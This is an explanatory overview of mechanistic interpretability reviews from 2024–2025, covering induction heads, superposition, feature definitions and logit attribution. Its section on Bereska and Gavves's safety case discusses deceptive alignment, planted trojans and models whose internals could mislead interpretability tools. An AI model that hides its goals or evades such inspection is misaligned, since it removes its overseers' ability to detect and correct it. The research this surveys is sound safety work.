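# Surveys, primers and open-problem papers in mechanistic interpretability, 2024–2025

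## The field before the reviews, and the terms they share

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by finding the internal computations that produce it. Developers design a language model's training, but they do not write the procedure the model uses to turn a prompt into an answer. That procedure forms during training, as an automatic process adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering this procedure to reconstructing readable source code from a program's compiled binary.

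Part of the motive is practical. Two models can give the same answers on every test while one relies on a brittle shortcut. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a tester who sees only the outputs cannot tell the two apart until one fails in use. Much of the rest is scientific curiosity, since researchers can observe and alter every number inside an artificial network, which nobody can do with a brain.

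Until 2024, the field's ideas were scattered across web articles, forum posts and a few papers. Between April 2024 and January 2025, five long reviews organized them into definitions, methods and a list of unsolved problems. All five assume the reader knows a small set of terms, which are easier to learn through one well-studied example.

### An example: the induction head

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model will tend to continue with "sat". More generally, if the text contains A followed by B, then A again, the model tends to predict B. Elhage and colleagues found the part of some very small models that does this and named it the *induction head*.

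The models studied are transformers, the architecture behind today's AI assistants. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates these lists in a series of stages called *layers*. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers a network computes internally for a given input are its *activations*. They change with each prompt, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed. Within a layer, *attention heads* move information from one token's position to another's. The feedforward block, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to the running list, which researchers call the residual stream.

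Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. At the start, the list at "sat" holds information only about the token "sat". The first head copies information from each token to the next, so the list at "sat" also records that "cat" came just before. The second head, the induction head itself, operates at the end of the prompt, where the current token is "cat". It matches "cat" against those records of preceding tokens, with the best match at "sat". It then copies "sat" forward, which raises that token's score as the next word.

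*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer cannot do this because B and the second A have no information in common until an earlier layer has copied information about the first A to B's position. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. They also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, although statistics about which words usually follow which could not have helped. So the model had learned a general procedure and was not looking up memorized word pairs.

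Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked how much of a model's behavior these heads explain. They studied *in-context learning*, which they defined as predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its beginning. Across 34 transformers, they found that most of this ability appeared during a short phase early in training, when induction heads also formed. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the improvement shifted too. They proposed that induction heads, including heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might carry out most in-context learning in models of any size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but acknowledged that it was mainly correlational for large models.

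### The rest of the vocabulary

A *neuron* is a single number inside a layer, or more exactly the place where the network computes that number. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for values in the feedforward block that have just passed through its nonlinear function, and calls other individual values "units" or "dimensions". In the simplest case, a neuron corresponds to one concept. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing that value pushes the model's output toward or away from blue things. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Researchers call such a neuron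 *polysemantic*, and a leading explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more things than they have neurons.

The field needs the word *feature* because of polysemantic neurons. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents internally, whether in one neuron or in a pattern across many. One example is "the previous token was 'cat'". The reviews disagree on the exact definition. Ferrando and colleagues count only properties that a human can interpret, while Bereska and Gavves also allow for features that no person would recognize.

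A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. The two cooperating heads in the induction example form a small circuit. Barez and colleagues still use induction heads as their first example when they explain the term in 2026.

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the network's activations. As *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes, they collect examples that vary in the property, run them through the network, save the activations, and train the probe on those activations alone. In the induction example, one could train a probe on the activations at each position to predict the token before it. If the probe succeeded after the first layer but failed before it, that would fit the account above.

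Räuker and colleagues note that a successful probe shows that a network contains information about a property, but not whether the network uses it. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may have been too small to learn the property.

An *intervention* gives better evidence about what a network uses. The researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and measures the effect on the output. The bluntest kind is *ablation*, which removes a component, often by setting its output to zero. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models had to pick up the pattern in artificial token sequences from the prompt. When the experimenters zeroed all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3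 billion parameters lost most of its performance but stayed above chance. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen other heads, and accuracy dropped slightly or hardly at all. This addresses the objection that removing any large set of heads breaks a model. The result for the largest model suggests that something besides induction heads was contributing. Because the sequences were artificial, the experiment provides little evidence about how much ordinary language prediction depends on induction heads.

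Ablation can also understate a component's role. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model that many interpretability researchers study, deleting one important head causes a later head to partly compensate, so the output changes less than the deleted head's normal contribution would suggest. *Activation patching* is a gentler intervention that replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Suppose the model processes one text in which "sat" follows "cat" and another in which "slept" follows "cat". If copying the induction head's output from the second run into the first shifts the prediction from "sat" toward "slept", that output contained information about which word to predict.

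### How newcomers learned the subject before 2024

For several years the best explanations of these ideas were on websites. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles about image-classifying networks that he and other OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), members of the group then moved to the AI company Anthropic and began a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, on language models. The article by Elhage and colleagues opened that series in December 2021, and the paper on in-context learning followed in March 2022.

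These articles were good teaching material. The first has companion videos and interactive diagrams that let a reader isolate one attention head and see where it attends in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. It also has a later correction notice, because a software bug had distorted one of the diagrams. Elhage and colleagues studied only models with at most two layers, and they left out the feedforward blocks, which they had found much harder to understand. They called this omission a major weakness. The field's best-explained example therefore came from models without the blocks that hold about two thirds of an ordinary language model's parameters.

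Neel Nanda, a co-author of that article, did the most to turn the material into a course of study. He wrote a glossary of the field's jargon, a guide for beginners and a software library, TransformerLens, for running experiments on small language models. In December 2022 he began a sequence of forum posts, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with posts on toy language models, circuits in real models, superposition and algorithmic tasks such as addition, among other areas. He graded each problem from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks, a C problem might fill an internship of two or three months, and a D problem was little more than an ambitious idea. One problem was to work out, from the weights, how a single interpretable neuron in a one-layer language model functions, which to his knowledge nobody had done. A reader, Jay Bailey,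 put the problems into a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that people could scan them quickly and find collaborators.

The list was soon out of date, and in July 2024 Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. The list did not discuss sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into more readable parts, which had by then become one of the most active areas of the field.

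Räuker and colleagues posted a conventional survey in July 2022. It covered more than 300 works and sorted methods by the part of the network each one explains: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Within each group, they separated methods that shape a network during training from methods that examine it afterward. They called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and complained that many papers showed only a method's best results, often on toy models, and treated plausible explanations as established ones. They wanted researchers to test methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and to say openly when a method worked only in some cases. The survey was limited as an introduction to language models because it covered neural networks in general, with one short subsection on the internals of transformers and another on circuits.

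As a result, the most accessible introductions were "scattered in a blog or list format", as Bereska and Gavves put it. They present their own review as a way to reduce *research debt*, a term from a 2017 essay by Olah and Shan Carter. A field builds up research debt when its members publish results faster than anyone digests them into clear explanations, common notation and sensible definitions. Programmers build up a similar debt when they write code in a hurry and leave the cleaning up for later. Each newcomer to the field then has to repeat the work of making sense of the original papers. A good explanation reduces the debt, and Olah and Carter argued that writing one deserves credit as research in its own right.

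Olsson and colleagues admitted that the first article on induction heads had been vague about what counts as one, using the name for a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They settled on a behavioral test that uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. A newcomer who read only the first article would have missed this definition. Popular tutorials also left out earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that these tutorials often began their account of work on language models in 2021 or 2022, although a separate community of language researchers had been publishing analyses of such networks since at least 2016.

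### The five reviews

A survey sorts published work and reports what it found, a primer teaches the concepts and notation that a reader needs in order to follow that work, and an open-problems paper sets out what the field cannot yet do and what it might try first. The five reviews include all three kinds. In order of first appearance they are:

- **April 2024: *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*,** by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves of the University of Amsterdam. They write for AI researchers and practitioners and call their review the first comprehensive one of the field. They have revised it since April, because the current text cites the reviews of May and July.
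- **May 2024: *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,** by Javier Ferrando, Gabriele Sarti, Arianna Bisazza and Marta R. Costa-jussà, of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, the University of Groningen and Meta's research laboratory FAIR. They offer a concise technical introduction, in one consistent notation, to models that generate text.
- **July 2024: *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*,** by Rai and colleagues. It takes the research task as its organizing unit, and Barez and colleagues describe it as friendly to beginners.
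- **2024: *The Quest for the Right Mediator*,** by Mueller and colleagues. They arrange the literature by causal mediator, meaning the kind of internal unit, such as a neuron or an attention head, through which an input affects the output.
- **January 2025: *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,** by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and 27 others from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, combined the contributors' views on behalf of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, with a warning that no individual author necessarily holds all of them. The paper is about which directions the field should put first. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in September of that year.

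## Bereska and Gavves: a review written for AI safety

Bereska and Gavves start with the smallest units in which a network might represent anything, then move on to circuits, to claims about what a whole language model represents, and finally to how this knowledge could make AI systems safer. They distinguish mechanistic interpretability from behavioral, attributional and concept-based approaches by its aim of recovering a network's entire computation, ideally in a form as explicit as pseudocode. The safety argument depends on the basic concepts, because a researcher searching a network for signs of deception needs to know what kind of thing to look for.

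### Two definitions of a feature

Bereska and Gavves's main definition of features is the units of a network's representations that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". If a model records a place's location as two numbers that amount to a latitude and a longitude, and these vary independently, the location is two features. A "dog breed" feature splits up for a different reason. Each dog has only one breed, so the feature is a mixture of simpler features that never occur together.

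Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, turned this idea into a formal test, and both examples are theirs. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point, in a space of one or more dimensions, to each input in some set. The feature is *reducible* if rotating and shifting that space can divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

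- The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The data are a mixture of non-overlapping parts, and one part has fewer dimensions because b is always zero there.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can do this.

Bereska and Gavves adopt the test in their glossary but loosen it, allowing any "transformation" where Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts. As a result, a circle can be irreducible under the original wording but reducible under the glossary's. When points are scattered around a circle, no rotation makes their two coordinates independent, because knowing how far right a point lies narrows down how high it can be. But polar coordinates describe the same points by an angle and a distance from the center, which may well be independent.

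Bereska and Gavves also give an alternative definition, in which features are whatever a network would assign to individual neurons if it had enough of them. The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions. They thought that counting any function of the input as a feature was too broad, because it would include "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand seemed too narrow, because a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold might discover a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. They preferred to count the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular and warned against settling on a definition too early.

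The review's two definitions of a feature can conflict. The main one allows an irreducible feature to have two or more dimensions, while the alternative favors one-dimensional features because a neuron's value is a single number.

### The toy model of superposition

The alternative definition assumes superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition could happen, and under what conditions, by training very small networks on synthetic data so that they knew every feature in advance.

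Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with some fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, because some features matter more to a task than others. The network compresses the n features into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, which is the direction the network uses to store that feature. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by importance:

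L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the features be equally important and independent, and let each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could store only the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. Or it could store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. With b = 0, the errors are as follows:

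| Input | Probability | h when sharing | Output when sharing | Error when sharing | Error when storing only the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Sharing fails only when both features occur at once and cancel out, which gives an expected loss of 2p². Storing one feature fails whenever the other occurs, which gives an expected loss of p. If p is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.02 for sharing and 0.1 for storing one feature. Setting the missing feature's bias to its average value would reduce the 0.1 only to 0.09.

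Sharing works better when features are rare because the two losses shrink at different rates. When features become ten times rarer, the loss from leaving one out falls tenfold, but the loss from sharing falls a hundredfold, because sharing causes an error only when both features are active at once. At p = 0.01, the loss from sharing is 50 times smaller. Above p = 0.5, features are active together so often that sharing is worse.

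Sharing helps only because of the ReLU. Without it, an input of (1, 0) would produce the output (1, −1), an error of 1. The expected loss from sharing would rise to 2p, which at every value of p is worse than storing only one feature. Elhage and colleagues found more generally that a linear version of their model never stored more features than it had dimensions. For inputs with a single active feature, they split the loss of the ReLU version into a benefit from representing each feature and a penalty for interference between features. The penalty depends on ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)², so two features in opposite directions do not interfere. A negative bias can also cancel the interference when Wⱼ · Wᵢ is positive but small.

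Whether sharing is better also depends on the features' importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p² and dropping the second gives a loss of Ip. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss only when p is below I/(1 + I). A second feature with a tenth of the first's importance is worth including only if features occur less than about 9 percent of the time. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in trained networks, the network left the second feature out, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension. They compare the sharp boundaries between these outcomes to phase changes in physics.

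With five features in two dimensions, the networks arranged features in regular shapes. When features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

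Bereska and Gavves present the toy model as a source of insight into networks trained on real data. Elhage and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Bereska and Gavves also cite evidence from real transformers, a 2023 probing study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found many features spread over combinations of neurons in early layers, while middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to single features.

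Polysemantic neurons are consistent with the superposition hypothesis but do not prove it, because Bereska and Gavves give two other possible causes. A network might store its features in directions that are at right angles to each other but do not line up with individual neurons, or random noise during training might lead it to spread each feature redundantly over several neurons. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models. They add that sparse autoencoders can recover readable features even without superposition, so the success of those tools does not prove that superposition occurs.

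The toy model has been more useful as a test bench, because researchers can check their results against the right answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, where the correct result is one mechanism per feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that use superposition but still sacrifice some features from networks that represent every feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) examines the link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network. Bereska and Gavves list this link as an open question. The paper reports that in toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness to such inputs, and vice versa. Nobody can yet measure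 superposition this exactly in a real model, because that would require knowing the model's true features.

### Are features directions?

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, features are directions in activation space. If so, a researcher can measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activations onto its direction, and can strengthen the feature by adding more of that direction to them.

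The transformer architecture gives a reason to expect this. Its layers consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a neuron in the next layer can read a direction in a single step, while a more complicated code might take several layers to unpack. Bereska and Gavves also cite experimental evidence. In older models that represented each word as a list of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a result close to "queen". Linear probes succeed on many concepts, and researchers have changed models' behavior by adding single directions, including one that controls whether a model refuses a request.

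A representation that seems nonlinear can also turn out to be linear when researchers probe for different categories. Li and colleagues trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and found that only a nonlinear probe could read the board from its activations. They had labelled the pieces as black or white. Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear probe was enough when they labelled the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's.

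The days of the week are a harder case. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible features with more than one dimension. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe activations with as few dictionary entries as possible, so it tends to cover a circle with many entries that point in similar directions. The researchers grouped similar entries, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and found the seven days arranged in order around a circle. The months formed a circle too.

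Engels and colleagues then scored how hard each group was to split. One score is the smallest amount of information that two coordinates share under any rotation, and the other is the largest fraction of points that fits in a narrow band. On both scores, the weekday group was harder to split than typical groups. They also report, from intervention experiments, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for arithmetic with days and months.

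Bereska and Gavves accept this as a clear case of nonlinear, multi-dimensional representation. However, Engels and colleagues explain that the circle lies in a flat plane, which is linear in the ordinary mathematical sense, so only the assumption of one dimension per feature fails. They still treat activations as sums of rarely active features, but let each feature occupy its own small subspace. This fits the review's main definition of a feature, which doesn't require features to be one-dimensional, but it contradicts the claim that every feature is a direction.

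Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases about early hours moved a day's activation toward the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through each day's average activation and moved activations along it at an early layer. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day's average and quickly in between, as if the model were switching among seven states.

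They reproduced the shifts with time of day, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. A more direct test used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model did represent the time of day, but mostly off the circle.

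The gaps between days stayed mostly empty in other conditions. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation moved inward from one day toward the center instead of around the circle. In excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text shifted all seven days together and largely preserved their arrangement.

Gupta and colleagues studied a single concept with seven separate values, so their result may not carry over to a continuous concept such as color. They also caution that low sensitivity to changes may not reliably identify the states a model uses. Even so, the result exposes a weakness in the formal test. If each day were an exact point, a line through two of them would contain two sevenths of the data, which would meet the mixture condition and make the circle count as reducible. Real activations scatter around these points, and Engels and colleagues use graded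 scores partly because real data rarely meet the strict conditions. Irreducibility is therefore a matter of degree. It also depends on the input texts, since two coordinates might be independent in one collection and correlated in another.

Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using that circle for the computation. Without an intervention, a picture of a circle is therefore only weak evidence that the model computes with it.

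Barez and colleagues now treat the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. This definition no longer requires a feature to be indivisible, but it does require causal evidence. It seems more practical, since a researcher can test for an effect on behavior without first proving that no simpler factors exist. The drawback is that several overlapping structures may qualify as features for the same concept.

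### Universality and simulation

Bereska and Gavves call a feature or circuit that recurs across models and tasks a *motif*. Induction heads are one example. Another is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines and appears in many image-classifying networks.

Bereska and Gavves describe two versions of the *universality hypothesis*. In the strong version, the same core features and circuits appear in all networks that learn similar tasks from similar data. In the weak version, networks follow common principles but implement them differently. If the strong version were true, researchers could study a mechanism once and then identify it in later models.

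The evidence favors the weak version. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues studied small networks that had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks used circuits from a common family, but which ones each network developed, and in what order, seemed arbitrary.

Two further hypotheses about the model as a whole come from a 2022 essay by the online writer janus. The *simulation hypothesis* says that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced it. Bereska and Gavves cite models that represent the board during chess or Othello, and others that represent places and dates along linear directions. These findings count against the view that language models only memorize which words go together. But representing a chessboard is much less than simulating the players, and the phrase "hard enough" makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

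The *prediction orthogonality hypothesis* is the claim that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill. Such a model might write convincingly as a ruthless schemer without being one. Bereska and Gavves support the hypothesis with conceptual arguments and cite no experiment on a model's internals. It matters to them because it suggests that interpretability researchers should look for any agents a model is simulating, or for the search processes those agents would need.

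### How they sort methods and studies

Bereska and Gavves sort methods mainly by whether a researcher observes a network or intervenes in it. Probes and sparse autoencoders are observational, while activation patching is an intervention. They also record whether a method applies during or after training, whether it covers part or all of the network, and whether it aims at a partial or full explanation. Several methods fit both sides of a division, so the scheme describes tendencies. They advise combining methods, for instance using a sparse autoencoder to find a candidate feature and then patching it to test whether it affects the network's behavior.

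Bereska and Gavves sort studies by when interpretation happens. *Intrinsic* work designs networks to be easier to interpret. One attempt changed the neurons' activation function, which gave more neurons a single meaning but made the rest harder to interpret. *Developmental* work follows a network through training, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. *Post-hoc* work examines finished models. Researchers doing this work have had to choose between size and completeness, explaining narrow behaviors in large models and nearly everything about very small ones that do tasks such as modular addition.

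### The argument that interpretability serves safety

Bereska and Gavves list many possible benefits without combining them into one argument, but most depend on the same few premises.

One premise of the review is that watching a model's outputs is not enough. Bereska and Gavves's main example is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while it pursues others. Such a model would pass behavioral tests by design, so evidence of the deception would have to come from inside the model. When they wrote, there was little evidence that deception had emerged in existing models, apart from a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They suggest practicing on *trojans*, harmful behaviors that researchers plant in a model and that appear only after a trigger. They acknowledge that trojans are an imperfect substitute, because a trojan usually changes behavior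 at once, while deception could develop gradually and remain entirely internal at first.

The argument also depends on the dangerous property leaving a trace that people can recognize. If it does, interpretability could give researchers better feedback on their safety methods, reveal new abilities before they appear in behavior, and document risks that have so far been theoretical. The earlier hypotheses matter here because a deception feature that corresponds to one direction would be far easier to find than one spread across several structures. Bereska and Gavves cite conflicting arguments about whether more capable models will use concepts closer to human ones or further from them. They also raise the possibility that training could produce models whose internals cause interpretability tools to give misleading results.

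Researchers would then have to find the trace in models of realistic size. Much of the evidence for current methods comes from small models and convenient tasks, a habit that Bereska and Gavves call "streetlight interpretability", after Stephen Casper. Manual analysis takes too long for large models, and people are inconsistent in judging what a component does. A model can also compensate for an ablation, which undermines any account that assumes fixed circuits. Bereska and Gavves see automation as the way to make progress. Algorithms can already search for circuits, and language models can describe neurons, but reliable automated interpretation of the largest models remained an open problem.

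Bereska and Gavves expect that understanding models more deeply will let people control them more reliably. Developers might delete dangerous knowledge from a model, or monitor it for dishonesty. The most ambitious proposal for alignment, meaning the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is to find a model's internal representation of human values and redirect its planning toward them. Another proposal is to extract a model's knowledge about the world without ever letting it act. The review includes no demonstration of either proposal.

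This step from explanation to control looks like the weakest in the argument. Barez and colleagues point out that a researcher can identify a mechanism correctly, confirm that it has a causal effect, and still fail to control the behavior reliably. Other parts of the network may compensate, and an intervention that works in one model or setting may fail in another. In addition, most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, while a deceptive plan could unfold over thousands.

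Bereska and Gavves also consider how interpretability research could cause harm. It had done little to make AI more capable in the past, but they note that the study of induction heads had already inspired new architectures. The precision that lets developers remove private data from a model could also help a government censor it, and knowledge of a model's internals could help attackers as well as defenders. A misleading explanation might lead people to trust a system they shouldn't. Some researchers therefore recommend publishing selectively.

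Bereska and Gavves consider automation necessary for interpreting large models, but they warn that automated research into how AI systems work could help those systems improve themselves faster. They do not say how to automate interpretability without this risk.

Bereska and Gavves also write that interpretability might help with dangers that arise inside a model, such as deception or a sudden jump in ability, but helps less with harmful economic structures that emerge from many systems acting together. Its value therefore depends on which dangers a person considers most likely, and they recommend studying governance and interactions among AI systems alongside it.

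## Ferrando and colleagues: a technical primer on transformer language models

Ferrando and colleagues explain the calculations that researchers run on a language model, leaving the case for safety to Bereska and Gavves. They cover *decoder-only* transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama, in which each position can use only the current token and the ones before it. Earlier surveys mostly covered encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence in both directions. Ferrando and colleagues chose decoder-only models for their success and popularity, and note that most of their explanations also apply to the other designs.

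The primer starts with the architecture and then sorts techniques into two families. *Behavior localization* techniques, such as activation patching, find which parts of the prompt or the model are responsible for a prediction. *Information decoding* techniques, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, find what the activations contain. This differs from Bereska and Gavves's division between observing and intervening, because some localization techniques only observe. The primer then catalogues the mechanisms that researchers had found in transformer language models by 2024.

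Some localization methods measure how each token in the prompt affects the model's prediction. A researcher can delete one token at a time and record how far the predicted token's probability falls, or calculate how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each token. The results can be hard to interpret because the model may predict a token for several reasons at once, such as grammar and meaning. Asking why the model predicted "Paris" instead of "Rome" helps because reasons that favor both cancel out. Ferrando and colleagues warn that popular methods of this kind often give conflicting results. The other localization methods examine the model's internals.

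### The residual stream as a sum

Each token starts as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Attention heads and feedforward blocks then add to that list. At position i, an attention head adds

head(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼM

The sum runs over position i and every earlier position, and xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j. The matrix M, called the head's OV matrix, determines what the head copies, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ determine where it copies from. To compute these weights, the head first scores how well position i matches each position j, using a second matrix called the QK matrix. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

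A feedforward block adds

FFN(x) = Σᵤ nᵤvᵤ

where nᵤ is the activation of neuron u and vᵤ is a fixed vector that belongs to that neuron. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to a memory. A neuron's input weights detect a pattern, and its output vector holds what the neuron adds when the pattern is present.

The residual stream at the last position is therefore a plain sum of the embedding e, the attention outputs a₁, a₂ and so on, and the feedforward outputs f₁, f₂ and so on:

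r = e + a₁ + a₂ + … + f₁ + f₂ + …

To make a prediction, the model compares r with an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the matching entries of r and u and adds up the products, which gives the token a score called a *logit*. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the comparison is linear, it splits into one term per component:

r · u = e · u + a₁ · u + a₂ · u + … + f₁ · u + f₂ · u + …

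### Direct logit attribution

Each term in the last equation is one component's *direct logit attribution*, the amount that the component directly adds to a token's logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually measure how much more a component adds to one token's logit than to another's.

A hypothetical model has one attention head, one feedforward block and a residual stream of two numbers. Its input is "The capital of France is". The output vector for "Paris" is (2, 1) and the one for "Rome" is (1, 2).

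| Component | What it adds | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Attention head | (3, 1) | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Feedforward block | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Total | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 | +3 |

If these were the only two tokens in the vocabulary, a difference of 3 would give "Paris" a probability of about 95 percent. The head and the feedforward block contribute equally to that difference.

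Yu and colleagues used this calculation in 2023 to study how models respond when a prompt contradicts something they have learned. They told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital. For each attention head, they calculated how much it favored "London" over "Warsaw". Some heads favored the answer in the prompt, and others favored the memorized one. When the researchers strengthened the output of either group, the models' answers shifted toward the answer that group favored. This second step matters because it intervenes on the model, while the attribution is only arithmetic on a single run.

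In real models the arithmetic isn't exact, because an operation called *LayerNorm* rescales the residual stream before the final comparison. It subtracts the stream's mean and divides by its standard deviation. That divisor depends on all the components together, so each component's contribution depends on the others. Researchers usually treat the divisor as a constant and accept some error.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured that error in direct logit attribution. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, redid the rescaling, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Direct logit attribution's estimates differed from the measured changes by an average of 49 percent of the typical change (confidence interval 30 to 66 percent). They then replaced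 the divisors with fixed numbers, one LayerNorm at a time, while training the model a little further. The error fell to zero, as it must when the divisors are fixed, and the model's predictions got only slightly worse. With an error of around half, direct logit attribution on ordinary models is better suited to picking out candidate heads than to measuring their effects. The modified models allow exact measurements, but their internals are only similar to those of the originals.

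### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, compares the residual stream after an intermediate layer with the output vectors, as if the model had skipped everything that follows. In the invented model, "Rome" leads by 1 after the embedding, then "Paris" leads by 1 after the attention head and by 3 at the end. On a real model, the lens shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer.

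The logit lens gives implausible words in some models. It relies on every layer storing information in the same form as the final layer, but earlier layers may use a different form. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed the *tuned lens*, which applies a learned translation to each layer's output before comparing it with the output vectors. Each translation is a matrix multiplication plus an added constant, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Ferrando and colleagues remark that even the ordinary output vectors can be seen as a probe with one class per token. The tuned lens is a trained probe in a fuller sense and has the usual weakness of probes.

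Direct logit attribution and the logit lens both leave out effects that pass through later layers. Suppose the feedforward block in the invented model responds to what the attention head wrote, and adds nothing when the head is absent. Deleting the head would then leave only the embedding, and the difference would drop from +3 to −1. The head's full effect is therefore 4, twice its direct logit attribution. For a component at an earlier position, direct logit attribution misses the whole effect. Whatever a feedforward block adds at "France" can reach the prediction only if a later head carries it to the last position, so the block's direct logit attribution is zero. The same is true of the first of the two heads in the induction example.

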